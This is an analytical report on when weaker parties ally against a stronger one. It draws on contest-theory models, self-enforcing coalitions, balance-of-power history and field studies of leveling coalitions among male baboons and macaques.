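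In a contest among three equally strong players, two ally against the third. If they win, they fight each other for the prize. Each then has an even chance of getting it but uses effort worth 1/8 of the prize. Winning the first fight is therefore worth only 3/8 of the prize to each ally, while it is worth the whole prize to the outsider. Each ally also bears the full burden of its own effort in the first fight, although its partner gets half of the benefit.

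The model's equations imply that each ally puts in less than half the effort it would in a three-way fight. Together, the two allies beat a single opponent as strong as each of them only 46 per cent of the time. Each ally's expected payoff, net of effort, is 0.15, compared with 0.22 if all three fought for themselves, while the outsider's rises from 0.22 to 0.41.

Esteban and Sákovics numerically checked every distribution of strength. They found no case in which two players would both want to ally, and the outsider always gained from an alliance. Making the allies' interests more similar reduces their loss, but the loss disappears only when their interests are identical.

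Their equations also apply when the outsider is stronger. Against an opponent with *s* = 3, two weak players would each expect 0.102 in a three-way fight but only 0.068 as allies. If the allies could reliably promise to split the prize equally without a second fight, each would again expect almost exactly 0.102, so they would do about as well as without an alliance. Most of the loss from allying therefore comes from the expected second fight.

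Esteban and Sákovics had earlier found that peaceful division could make an alliance worthwhile, at least when the third player was much weaker than the two allies together. The weak most need allies in the opposite case, when the third player is strong.

They argue that Skaperdas's result therefore fails once players choose their effort. That may be too strong, since their contest success function simply adds the allies' contributions. With their equations and *s* = 3, increasing returns can make up for free-riding, so that joining pays, if fighting side by side makes the allies' effort at least 1.7 times as effective. Under the square law, two allies would be twice as effective together as separately, which is enough. Against an equally strong opponent, the required factor is about 2.1, so the square law would not quite be enough.

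Limited resources can also make an alliance worthwhile. Bloch describes a model by Kovenock and Konrad in which whoever spends the most is certain to win, and no player can spend more than its budget. Suppose the prize is 1, the strong player has a budget of 0.3 and two weaker players have 0.2 each. Without an alliance, the strong player expects to gain 0.1 and the others nothing. If the weaker players combine their spending, the strong player expects to gain nothing and each weaker player expects to gain 0.15, even though they later compete with each other for the prize. In this model, an alliance is worthwhile when the two weaker budgets together exceed the strong player's and all three budgets add up to less than the prize. The first condition is Caplow's threshold again, with budgets in place of strengths.

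Who joins an alliance can matter as much as how many join. *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (2015) describes experiments with three players who differed in how much they wanted to win. Weakly motivated players had an incentive to enter an alliance and rely on strongly motivated ones, who therefore preferred to stand alone. An alliance open to anyone could attract the people who would contribute least.

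### A cost for each member

The following example is this report's own calculation. One player of strength *s* and *n* players of strength 1 compete for a prize of 1. Strengths are fixed, and the contest success function has the ratio form. The weaker players can form a coalition. If it wins, its members divide the prize equally without another fight. Each member loses *c* whether or not the coalition wins.

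If everyone fights alone, each weak player's expected share of the prize is 1/(*s* + *n*). If all the weak players join and their strengths add, the coalition wins with probability *n*/(*s* + *n*) and each member gets 1/*n* of the prize. Each member's expected share is still 1/(*s* + *n*), so joining gains nothing and any cost makes it a loss.

Under the square law, the coalition's strength is *n*², and each member expects *n*/(*s* + *n*²). The gain from joining, before the cost, is

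*n*/(*s* + *n*²) − 1/(*s* + *n*) = (*n* − 1)*s* / ((*s* + *n*²)(*s* + *n*))

Joining pays if this is greater than *c*. For ten weak players it works out as follows:

| Strength ratio, *s* | Coalition's chance of winning | Each weak player expects alone | Each expects in the coalition, before cost | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
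| 20 | 83% | 0.033 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| 32 | 76% | 0.024 | 0.076 | 0.052 |
| 50 | 67% | 0.017 | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| 300 | 25% | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 789 | 11% | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

With a cost of 0.05, joining is worthwhile only when *s* is between 20 and 50. With a cost of 0.01, it is worthwhile when *s* is between about 1.3 and about 789. If the cost is above 0.052, joining is never worthwhile.

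There is a lower limit because the strong player takes little from the others when *s* is small. Even a coalition that was certain to win could give each of its ten members only a tenth of the prize, and when *s* is 5, each already expects two-thirds of that by fighting alone. As *s* rises, the weak players' prospects worsen faster outside the coalition than inside it, so joining becomes more attractive. There is an upper limit because the coalition's chance of winning eventually becomes so small that the gain from joining no longer covers the cost.

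Neither limit marks the point where the coalition becomes more likely to lose than to win. Ten challengers have a strength of 100 under the square law, so they have at least an even chance when *s* is 100 or less. With a cost of 0.05, they stop joining when *s* reaches 50, although they would still win two times out of three. With a cost of 0.01, they will attack an opponent that would beat them eight times out of nine, because fighting alone is practically hopeless and the cost of an attempt is small.

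Ten individuals may not all be able to reach the strong player at once. If only three can, the crowding formula from the discussion of Lanchester's laws gives the group a strength of 27 instead of 100. Joining then never pays at a cost of 0.05. At a cost of 0.01, it pays when *s* is between about 2 and 131.

Larger coalitions aren't always more willing to fight, because they divide the same prize among more members. Under the square law with a cost of 0.05, joining pays for a group of four when *s* is between 1.7 and 38, and for a group of eight when it is between 9 and 59. For a group of ten the upper limit falls to 50, and for a group of eleven joining doesn't pay at any strength. Larger coalitions would do better if the prize grew with the group, or if the cost to each member fell as more joined.

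### Some join and others don't

The calculation compares everyone joining with nobody joining. Suppose instead that *s* is 30 and only some of the ten join, while the rest fight for themselves. Compared with having no coalition, each member gains 0.023 in a coalition of two, 0.040 in a coalition of three and 0.052 in a coalition of four. If joining has a cost of 0.05, a coalition therefore needs at least four individuals who trust one another to take part. Members gain the most, 0.061 each, in a coalition of six, but those left out do worse than if no coalition had formed.

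The collective action problem also arises if those who don't fight still get an equal share of the prize. If nine members fight instead of ten, the coalition's chance of winning falls only from 77 to 73 per cent. By staying out, the tenth member would lose less than 0.004 in expected winnings and save 0.05. An individual's decision to join therefore depends heavily on whether the coalition can deny a share to those who didn't help.

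### Ratios or differences

These limits also depend on the ratio form of the contest success function, which gives even a badly outmatched coalition a small but useful chance of winning. In the difference form, that chance shrinks much faster as the coalition's disadvantage grows.

Suppose that each additional unit of strength multiplies a side's odds by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*). Ten challengers whose strengths add up then have a 1/(1 + e^(*s* − 10)) chance of beating an opponent of strength *s*. Joining pays when *s* is between about 3.3 and 10 at a cost of 0.05, and between about 1.1 and 12.2 at a cost of 0.01. Cutting the cost fivefold raises the upper limit by only about a fifth, whereas in the ratio form it raised the limit almost sixteenfold.

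Joining can benefit members here even though a coalition's strength is just the sum of its members' strengths. This is consistent with Skaperdas because the formula itself provides the increasing returns. In a fight between several sides, it gives one side of strength 10 far more weight than ten sides of strength 1 combined.

Cant (2012), in *Suppression of Social Conflict and Evolutionary Transitions to Cooperation*, suggests when to use each form for animals. If two females lay eggs in a shared nest and their offspring scramble for food, each mother's success depends on her share of the eggs, so the ratio form fits. If the females kill each other's young, the difference form fits better, because a female who kills none may still have some surviving offspring. Cant also applies the difference form to policing and mate guarding. Attacks on a male baboon guarding a female seem to belong there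 too, which would make the narrower limits more realistic for them.

The choice of form also affects what happens if nobody joins. In the ratio form, a player that makes no effort gets nothing if its opponent makes any, so everyone always has a reason to fight. In the difference form of Cant's two-player model, which has no coalitions, the weaker player sometimes does best to give up while the stronger one keeps investing in the conflict. A weak individual that can keep something by giving in has less to gain from joining a coalition.

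## Whether a winning coalition holds together

In many of the contest games above, allies who win fight each other for the prize, and chance helps decide who gets it. Some economists and political scientists have studied games without chance, in which each player's power is a fixed number and any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else. The winners can then eliminate one another by the same rule, so each player has to work out who will be left at the end before deciding whether to join a group.

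### Self-enforcing coalitions

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed a game of this kind in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). The game models societies where no institution can hold the powerful to their promises. Eliminated players get nothing and never return, and their power is lost. In the simplest version, the remaining players divide the society's resources in proportion to their power.

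A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both self-enforcing and strong enough to take over. This definition is recursive, so one applies it by starting with the smallest groups. A single player is self-enforcing because there is nobody else to expel. Two players of unequal power are not, because the stronger one has more than half of their combined power and will eliminate the weaker.

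A coalition of three players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 is self-enforcing. No player has more than half of the total power of 12. Any two together do, but once they expelled the third, the stronger would eliminate the weaker. The weaker player foresees this and refuses to take part. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it their key insight that a coalition holds together because the smaller groups that could overthrow it would not hold together themselves.

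If several self-enforcing coalitions each have more than half of the power, the one with the least total power takes over. Any two such coalitions have at least one member in common, and that member gets a larger share in the coalition with less power. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everyone stays.

### Three challengers against the strongest

Suppose a player with a power of 10 joins the players with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is now 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win.

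1. The 10 can't win alone.
2. The 10 could win with any one of the others, but would then eliminate its partner. Nobody accepts.
3. The 10 could also win with any two of the others. Even the 4 and the 5 have only 9 between them, so the 10 would eliminate both partners afterwards. Again nobody accepts.
4. Without the 10, no pair has more than 9, which is too little.
5. The 3, the 4 and the 5 together have 12, which is enough. Once the 10 has gone, they are the self-enforcing trio described above.

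The three weaker players therefore remove the strongest and then coexist. If the strongest player had a strength of 13 instead of 10, it would outweigh the other three combined and eliminate them. At 12, neither side has more than half, and all four players stay. In this example, as in Caplow's triads, the weaker players fail only when their combined strength is too low to win.

Now suppose the strongest player still has a power of 10, but the second strongest has 8 instead of 5. The challengers have a combined power of 15, so they outweigh the strongest by 5 instead of 2. But if they removed the strongest, the player with 8 would have more than half of the remaining power and would eliminate the players with 3 and 4. Those two therefore refuse to join.

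The 8 can't join with the 10 alone, because the 10 would then eliminate it. They need a third member to prevent this. If they include the 3, the 3 and the 8 together have 11, so the 10 can't dominate them, and the 8 can't dominate the other two either. The 4 would also work, but it would claim a larger share, so the 3, the 8 and the 10 combine and eliminate the 4.

| Powers | Challengers' combined power against the strongest | Who remains |
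|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 12 against 10 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 12 | 12 against 12 | Everyone |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 12 against 13 | 13 |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | 15 against 10 | 3, 8 and 10 |

Inequality among the challengers can therefore protect the strongest player. With three challengers of unequal power, a victory lasts only if the three together outweigh the strongest player and the most powerful challenger does not outweigh the other two. If the strongest player has a power of 10 and two of the challengers have 3 and 4, the third challenger must have between 3 and 7, because the three cannot win if it has less than 3 and the other two cannot trust it if it has more than 7.

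The strength ratio alone would be misleading here. The strongest player loses to challengers of strength 3, 4 and 5, even though it is 2.5 times as strong as their average. It survives against challengers of strength 3, 4 and 8, when it is only twice as strong as their average.

A powerful challenger might gain by weakening itself. In the coalition with the 3 and the 10, the 8 gets 8/21 of the resources, or 38 per cent. If it gave up 2 units of power, the 3 and the 4 could safely join it against the 10, and it would get 6/13, or 46 per cent. But the 3 and the 4 would have to be sure it could not recover those 2 units after the victory.

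These outcomes depend on how much power an expulsion requires. Acemoglu and colleagues allow the requirement to be higher than half. If it is 55 per cent, the 8 can no longer eliminate the 3 and the 4, because it has only 53 per cent of the power in that trio. The three of them have 60 per cent of the power in the whole group, so they can now remove the 10. A rule that protects small members against their allies can thus make a rebellion possible, but it can also protect the strongest player. In a group of a 3, a 4, a 5 and a 10, the three smaller members have just under 55 per cent of the power, so they can no longer remove the 10. Instead, the 10 combines with the 4 and the 5 to eliminate the 3.

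### Too many allies

Inequality isn't the only source of distrust. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when players have nearly equal power and a bare majority is enough, only coalitions of certain sizes are self-enforcing: 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A coalition of four fails because three of its members can expel the fourth and then remain together. A coalition of seven holds because three members have too little power to take over, while groups of four, five or six would break up. (The players must differ slightly in power. Exact equals might take the gamble described in the opening example.)

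This affects how many challengers it takes to remove a stronger player. The table below applies the same rules to a strong player with power 3.5 and challengers with power of about 1 each.

| Number of challengers | Who remains |
|---|---|
| 3 | The strong player alone |
| 4 | Everyone |
| 5 or 6 | The strong player and four challengers |
| 7 | All seven challengers |
| 8 to 10 | Seven of the challengers |
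| 11 | The strong player and four challengers |

Four challengers are strong enough to win, but they don't attack, because three of them would then expel the fourth, who is therefore better off if the strong player stays. Seven challengers remove the strong player, because each can expect to avoid expulsion afterwards. With eleven challengers, a group of seven no longer has more than half of the total strength, but the strong player and four challengers together do.

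These exact numbers are unreliable because they assume that every player correctly predicts a series of expulsions and that the remaining members lose nothing by expelling someone. In the opening example, four equal rebels stayed together only because they would have lost too much in a second fight. The general problem seems more realistic. A coalition may need a member to win but not to keep power afterwards, which gives that member good reason to hesitate.

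### When the threatened can pay

In the game above, the victors destroy their opponents' power. States can often capture it instead, as land, people or money, and can give some of it away to avoid an attack. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, built a game on this idea, in which leaders want more resources but care first about their country's survival. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *Resource stability and the balance of power*, developed the game further.

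A coalition with more than half of all resources can conquer the other states and divide what they owned. A state with more than half can do this alone, so no coalition can stop it. If the other *n* states have equal resources, the threshold is *s* = *n*, where *s* is the strong state's resources divided by those of any one other state.

Below this threshold, the game has two kinds of stability. *Balance of Power and System Stability* calls a system stable if every state can guarantee its own survival, and resource-stable if every state can also keep its resources.

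A state can guarantee its survival if it is necessary to at least one winning coalition. If four states have resources of 1, 6, 7 and 8, any two of the larger three form a winning coalition because they have more than half of the total of 22. The smallest state never changes whether a coalition wins, so no other state has a reason to protect it. If the resources are instead 3, 4, 5 and 10, each state is necessary to some winning coalition. The state with 3, for example, is necessary both to a coalition with the largest state and to one with the other two.

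A threatened state that is necessary to a coalition can save itself by giving up some of its resources. Suppose the 5 and the 10 threaten the 3. The 3 can give 1 unit to the 10, which then has 11, exactly half of the total. The other three can't conquer it, since they also have 11 together. None of them will help it conquer another state either, because it would then have more than half and could conquer its helper too. The system therefore stops changing, and the 3 survives with 2 units.

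The strongest state can also use this method. If the states with 3, 4 and 5 units threaten the state with 10, it can give 6 units to the state with 5, which then has 11, half of the total. That state has no reason to continue the attack, because it can't hope for more than half while any rival survives. With the same numbers, the strongest player is eliminated in the game of Acemoglu and colleagues, but here it survives with 4 units.

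Which game fits better depends largely on whether strength can be transferred, as when a king gives away a province. A strong man can't transfer his physical strength, although he might be able to share his food. The result for states also requires that the payment be made before the attack begins and that both sides agree on its value.

In another model of the balance of power, states move one after another. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, uses this model to show that systems of two to five states can be stable even when one state can gain only what others lose.

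### How much a dominant player changes the incentive to unite

These games show whether a coalition can survive, but are less useful for measuring how strongly its members want one. Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, tries to measure that desire in a network of agents. Each agent divides its power between itself and the others, and can use it to help or harm them. In his calculations, a unit of power used to help gives the recipient 2 units, while a unit used to harm destroys 3.

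An agent's utility at any moment is its own power raised to the power 2.25, divided by the sum of the squares of everyone's power. Because of the squares, one large rival lowers an agent's utility much more than several small ones with the same total power. If four agents have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the squares sum to 150, and the strongest agent contributes 100 of that. If that agent disappeared and the others lost no power, each of their utilities would triple.

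Poulshock adds up an agent's utility over time, giving less weight to the future, and calls the result PrinceRank, after Machiavelli's *The Prince*. When all agents are the same size, two that begin to cooperate each raise their PrinceRank by a factor of 2.7. When a more powerful agent is present, the factor is 4.7. If that agent is already attacking them, the factors are smaller (1.4 and 1.8), but its greater power still increases the gain from uniting.

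However, an agent that wants an ally may not want to rebel. In Poulshock's examples, most rebels have a lower PrinceRank than if nobody had rebelled, and agents who stay out benefit from the fighting without sharing the losses. Only the second-largest agent prefers a rebellion by everyone, and it ends up with the highest PrinceRank. Once the dominant agent has fallen, the victors form a new hierarchy. The weaker rebels in his example eventually gain, but the second-largest agent resembles the agent of strength 8 that those of strength 3 and 4 were afraid to join.

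The dominant agent can also divide its opponents. In an example from Poulshock, it attacks one of two allied opponents and offers to cooperate with the other, which then does better by deserting its partner.

The factors of 2.7 and 4.7 depend on settings that Poulshock chose because they seemed to produce the behaviour he wanted, so they don't estimate anything in the real world. PrinceRank also assumes that every agent will keep doing what it is doing now, although a dominant agent would probably respond when others united against it. The comparison makes it more plausible that dominance encourages alliances, but it doesn't show how dominant an agent must be before others ally against it.

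### Did states combine against the strongest?

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states do combine in this way, and that lasting domination is therefore rare. History provides a rough test of this prediction, but most of the supporting evidence came from modern Europe, the region the theory was designed to explain.

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) carried out eight case studies covering more than two thousand years for *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) published the studies in full in *The Balance of Power in World History*.

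The researchers counted a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. They counted an alliance as balancing only if its purpose was to check a state that might dominate the whole system. A state that joined the potential dominator against a local enemy was helping the strong, even if it saw itself as balancing against that enemy. States could also balance without allies, by building up their own forces or copying the leading state's methods.

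Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that their findings contradicted any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. In their cases, as Kaufman and colleagues put it, the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They therefore also examined whether states had tried to balance and failed, since a theory might correctly predict how states respond to a threat even if it wrongly predicts that the response will succeed.

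Kaufman and colleagues describe several reasons why a winning coalition might not hold together. States far from the threat can leave the fighting to its neighbours. Very weak states can add little to a coalition, so they may submit in return for milder treatment. States often cannot tell until late which state is the real danger. An ambitious state can also offer some of its opponents a reward for staying out or changing sides.

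More than one state may also want to dominate, so a coalition that brings down the dominant power can clear the way for a new one. A state may reasonably prefer a stronger but distant power to a slightly weaker one on its border. Its position is similar to that of the players with strengths 3 and 4, who keep the player with strength 10 in place because they are more afraid of the one with strength 8.

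The case studies are good evidence against the claim that balances form everywhere, since Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known advocate, made that claim for all the centuries we can contemplate. They are weaker evidence about thresholds, because we can't tell from the outcome alone why a state came to dominate. It might have been that nobody could match it, that its rivals had too much to lose by fighting it, or that they distrusted one another.

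Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2009) criticised the study in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?*, published in the same journal. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon summarised his own review of four books on the subject. He concluded that the stronger versions of the theory are untenable given the combined evidence and arguments, but that there is a case for keeping a weak version. States might still feel pressure to balance against a leading power, even if this pressure doesn't reliably produce a balance.

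Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, one of the leaders of the historical project, went further and proposed a threshold. As Stuenkel (2015) describes their argument, which they applied to the United States after the Cold War, once one state holds enough of the power, the pressures that normally constrain it largely stop working. The games above have such a threshold at half of all power, but distrust and the temptation to let others do the work of opposing a leading state could protect it well before it reaches that point.

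## Leveling coalitions among male primates

Primatologists can watch coalitions form, record who wins, and use DNA to find out which males fathered the infants. With less direct evidence, historians can seldom tell whether a dominant state's rivals were too weak to fight it or just unwilling. Pandit and van Schaik built their model of leveling coalitions for the primate data. They assume that the attackers keep their old ranks afterwards and that the number of fertilisations is fixed, so whatever the attackers gain, other males lose.

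### The one-half threshold

The contest potential, *b*, is how much payoff falls from one rank to the next. It is high if one male can keep every fertile female to himself. It is lower if the group has many females, or if their fertile periods are long or overlap, because he can't guard them all.

Suppose the top male gets 1, and call the combined payoff of everyone below him *T*. The second male gets 1 − *b*. If the group has no limit on its size, the males below the second male get *T* times as much as he does, because every step down the hierarchy is the same. So

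*T* = (1 − *b*) + (1 − *b*)*T*

which gives

*T* = (1 − *b*)/*b*

Since the model adds up payoffs as if they were strengths, the lower males can beat the top male only if *T* is more than 1, which gives the threshold of one half. In a real group they have less than *T*, so the threshold falls to 0.48 for five males and 0.38 for three.

With five males and *b* = 0.3, the lower four have payoffs of 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24 relative to the top male's. These add up to 1.77 times his payoff, so the four can beat him. At *b* = 0.6, their payoffs are 0.4, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03, which add up to 0.65 times his. Adding more males would raise this total to 0.67 at most.

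Extra males add so little to a coalition because each is much weaker than the one before. At *b* = 1/2, the top male is only twice as strong as the second but 512 times as strong as the tenth. If the challengers were all equally strong, as in most of the earlier examples, enough of them could always win.

### Who gains from leveling

A successful coalition lowers the effective value of *b* and so flattens the payoffs of the whole group. No member will agree to a change that reduces his own payoff. Pandit and van Schaik only need to check this for the strongest member, because if he gains, so do the others. These are the shares of all fertilisations in the group of five, starting from *b* = 0.3:

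| Rank | Before leveling | Leveled to *b* = 0.2 | Complete equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| 4 | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| 5 | 9% | 12% | 20% |

The second male loses from leveling, so he has no reason to join. The other three have a combined strength of 1.07, which is just enough to succeed without him. All three gain from leveling, right up to complete equality.

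Smaller coalitions need a group that is already more equal. The third and fourth males can win as a pair only if *b* is below 0.25, and the fourth and fifth only if it is below 0.18. The second and third could win at any value below 0.38, but the second male would end up worse off.

Representing success this way means that a coalition's victory also benefits males ranked below it who did nothing, and takes payoff from high-ranking males whom nobody attacked. Pandit and van Schaik accept this odd side effect in return for a model with a single main parameter. They argue that it matters only for small coalitions of high-ranking males, which are rare in the model.

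### The baboon data

To get predictions, Pandit and van Schaik checked every possible coalition of neighbouring ranks in a group of 11 males, across the whole range of *b*, and counted those that worked. They compared the results with three groups of East African baboons from two field studies.

A variant of the model adds a coordination cost, which reduces each member's payoff by 0.004 of the group's total payoff for every pair of males in the coalition. A coalition of two has one pair, so the cost is trivial. A coalition of six has 15 pairs, so each member loses 0.06 of the total, about two-thirds of an average male's share.

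| | Model without costs | Model with coordination costs | Baboons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of coalition | Most often 6 of 11 males | Smaller | Averages of 2.1 to 2.9 in three studies |
| Rank of members | Middle to low, most often about 8th of 11 | Concentrated near the bottom | Middle to low |
| Distance in rank between two partners | Usually small | Smaller still | Usually small, much as in the model without costs |

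Without coordination costs, the model correctly predicts the ranks of coalition members but predicts coalitions that are far too large. Adding the costs improves the fit on size but worsens it on the other two measures. In two groups at Amboseli in Kenya, for example, coalitions were small but consisted mainly of middle-ranking males. Pandit and van Schaik conclude that coordination costs probably don't determine coalition size.

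They suggest two other explanations. Most members of leveling coalitions are past their prime, and a group may contain few such males. Also, only one partner gets the female each time, so the benefits even out only over many coalitions, and a male in a large coalition might struggle to track whether he is getting his share. The mismatch may also be less serious than it looks, because males would not necessarily choose every coalition that could work. A pair that can win has little reason to recruit four more.

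The threshold may explain a difference between baboon populations that had puzzled primatologists. Males form coalitions in all East African populations but not in southern Africa. In the southern species, top-ranking males tend to monopolise paternity, which suggests a high *b*, whereas in East Africa siring success falls less steeply with rank.

The model predicts this pattern, but the reasoning is partly circular. Leveling coalitions flatten payoffs, so groups that have them would show a low *b* even if it had started higher. Pandit and van Schaik admit that this makes an independent estimate of *b* almost impossible, but they offer some indirect evidence. A higher-ranking East African male can't simply displace a male who is already guarding a female, whereas top-ranking long-tailed macaques easily do so.

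The same feedback should also make the hierarchy unclear. As leveling becomes common, high rank brings less benefit, so males have less reason to fight over it. Observers have found unclear hierarchies in one of the baboon groups and in some groups of Barbary and Japanese macaques.

### Coalitions that change ranks

Van Schaik and colleagues extended the model to coalitions whose members permanently rise in rank. In the simplest case, the second- and third-ranking males overthrow the top male and each moves up one place. The model subtracts a penalty for allying from both each ally's gain and the coalition's strength.

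Suppose that each ally in the group of five loses the equivalent of 3 per cent of all fertilisations by taking part. At *b* = 0.1 the pair could easily win, but the third male would gain only 2 per cent by moving up, less than he would lose. At *b* = 0.3 he would gain nearly 8 per cent, and the pair is still just strong enough. At *b* = 0.6 he would gain more than 14 per cent, but the pair is far too weak. So leveling coalitions should occur at low *b* and rank-changing coalitions like this one at intermediate *b*. At high *b*, van Schaik and colleagues expect a strong male to help a weaker relative rise to a place below his own.

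They found seven published or privately reported cases in which males overthrew a male who ranked above all of them. Each involved two allies, and six of the seven targeted the top male, as the model predicts. But at least four occurred in groups where *b* was above one half, and not all of these groups were captive. The six examples of leveling coalitions fitted the model better, since *b* was low or medium in all of them. Most of these values of *b* were rough, and some came from other groups of the same species.

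The one-half threshold therefore fails for rank-changing coalitions. Van Schaik and colleagues attribute this to their measure of strength, and suggest that males' combined fighting abilities may still be enough when their combined payoffs are not.

### Field tests

A stricter test needs an estimate of *b* that coalitions can't affect. Young, Schülke and Ostner (2014), in *How males form coalitions against group rivals and the Pandit/van Schaik coalition model*, calculated the share of matings the top male would get if he could guard one female at a time, given how many appeared fertile on each day. They recorded 393 coalitions during 3,645 hours of observation of wild Barbary macaques in Morocco and Assamese macaques in Thailand. Young (2013) gives the counts for each group in his doctoral thesis, *Cooperation and competition in wild male Barbary macaques*:

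| Group | Contest potential | Coalitions of two against one | Both allies ranked below the target | Of these, in a sexual context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbary, Scarlet group, 2010 | 0.78 | 35 | 9 | 4 |
| Barbary, Green group, 2010 | 0.76 | 82 | 10 | 4 |
| Barbary, Green group, 2009 | 0.50 | 177 | 15 | 5 |
| Assamese, 2006–2008 | 0.34 | 99 | 5 | 0 |

Young classed a coalition as leveling if it occurred in a sexual context. Leveling coalitions were rare at high contest potential, as expected, but they were absent where it was lowest. The share of coalitions that attacked upwards rose with contest potential, from 5 per cent in the Assamese group to 26 per cent in the Scarlet group. Contest potential can't be the whole explanation, because a free-ranging group of Barbary macaques in Germany had a value of 0.53, nearly the same as the Green group's, but a share of 41 per cent, about five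 times the Green group's.

Young's explanation for the Assamese macaques is that males can't tell when a female is fertile, so breaking up one pairing brings little immediate benefit. Males may do better by building an alliance that raises both partners' ranks over several years. Males in this group who often joined coalitions did later rise in rank.

One episode in the Green group shows how much can depend on a particular partner. The fifth-ranking male left for about a month. When he came back, he and the second-ranking male repeatedly attacked the top male. The top male and the second-ranking male swapped ranks, but the ally stayed fifth. The second-ranking male took part in coalitions against the former top male about three times as often when this ally was present as when the ally was away. A model based on rank doesn't explain why the fifth-ranking male helped, or why his presence made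 such a difference. Young thinks the model is missing social bonds, since strongly bonded males are more reliable partners.

Average coalition size was between 2 and 2.3 in every group, regardless of the contest potential or the number of available males. This again contradicts the prediction that coalitions grow as *b* falls.

Comparisons across many species have given the model's general idea more support. Bissonnette, Franz and colleagues (2014), in *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates*, compiled data on 86 groups of 38 species. After allowing for how closely the species are related, they found that males were more likely to form coalitions in species with many males per group and less contest competition. Brain measures, including relative neocortex size, did not predict coalitions. This was evidence against a long-standing view that coalitions are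 rare in animals because they demand too much intelligence.

In *A trait-based approach to understand the evolution of complex coalitions in male mammals*, Olson and Blumstein (2009) also found more complex coalitions where females were fertile for longer and groups were larger. But these studies combine different kinds of coalitions, so they support a link between coalitions and low contest competition without testing whether anything changes when that competition reaches one half.

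### Payoff in place of strength

Adding up payoffs is the model's most doubtful step. Suppose three males have fighting strengths of 10, 9 and 8. The strongest might win all his one-on-one fights and so get 90 per cent of the matings. He would then be unbeatable in the model, although the other two have a combined strength of 17.

Pandit and van Schaik defend the step by arguing that motivation matters more than strength, and that a male with a larger payoff has more to fight for. This makes some sense for the defender. But a challenger's motivation should depend on how much he could gain, which is greatest in groups where his current payoff is smallest.

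The alternative is to measure fighting ability directly, as Noë had tried with baboons. Bissonnette, de Vries and van Schaik (2009), in *Coalitions in male Barbary macaques*, estimated each male's competitive ability from field observations and studied 90 attacks by two males on one. The difference between the allies' strength and the target's accounted for up to 78.6 per cent of the outcomes, but 72.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded, so predicting success every time would have been nearly as accurate. Targets fought back more often when the two sides were closer in strength. The males may have relied on simple rules of thumb rather than estimating strength.

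Neumann, Kulik and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates*, faced a similar problem with wild crested macaques in Indonesia. They calculated dominance scores from the outcomes of conflicts and rescaled them from 0 for the bottom male to 1 for the top male. On this scale the bottom male adds nothing to any coalition, which is clearly an artefact. They doubt that such scores can simply be added, and that coalitions are strictly either feasible or infeasible.

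Coalitions won all 128 recorded conflicts, including some in which the allies' combined scores were lower than the target's. None of these coalitions was leveling. Afterwards, members tended to rank higher than expected and targets lower, with the largest difference after 10 to 30 days.

### When the top males combine

Pandit and van Schaik assume that high-ranking males never unite against a leveling coalition. They say that nobody has observed such an alliance in nature, and they suspect that the males just below the top would rarely benefit from one.

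In the example with five males, however, the second male has a reason to side with the top male, because his share falls from 25 to 20 per cent if the lower three level the group completely. Together the top two have a strength of 1.7, against 1.07 for the lower three. If the top two were always allied, the lower three could win only when *b* was below about 0.15, compared with 0.32 against the top male alone. In a very large group, a lasting alliance between the top two would lower the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.29.

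The model's assumptions also imply that in a very large group where *b* is below one half, the males who lose by leveling always have more than half of the total payoff. If all of them defended the existing order, no leveling coalition could win. They might not all defend it, because defence is also a collective action problem, and the second male may prefer to let the top male take the risk.

Top males also form coalitions for other purposes. Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, collected 19 sets of observations of male primates. In 14 of them, coalitions of males who both outranked their target were more common than coalitions of males who ranked below it. Ihara points out that the original model excludes coalitions of higher-ranking males by assumption, because each member could have beaten the target alone. They may still serve to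 intimidate potential rebels. Neumann and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the coalitions in the groups they studied were of this kind, and suggest that such coalitions help males keep ranks they would otherwise lose.

High-ranking males can also combine to make a group less equal. Toyoda, Maruhashi and colleagues (2020), in *Mate sharing in male stump-tailed macaques as a possible case of coalition-like behavior*, observed five groups in Thailand. In two groups the top male monopolised mating. In the other three, two or three males at a time stayed close to a female and mated with her in turn without fighting. The males who shared matings accounted for 93 to 97 per cent of the matings with ejaculation by males of their own group.

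Toyoda and colleagues adapted the Pandit and van Schaik model by letting an alliance between top-ranking males raise *b* instead of lowering it. If joint guarding raises *b* by half and reduces each ally's payoff by a tenth, their formula implies that the top two males in a large group both gain when *b* is below 0.34. They gain from sharing because neither can guard the females well alone. This range of *b* overlaps with the range in which lower-ranking males could level the group, so a low *b* may lead to either kind of alliance.

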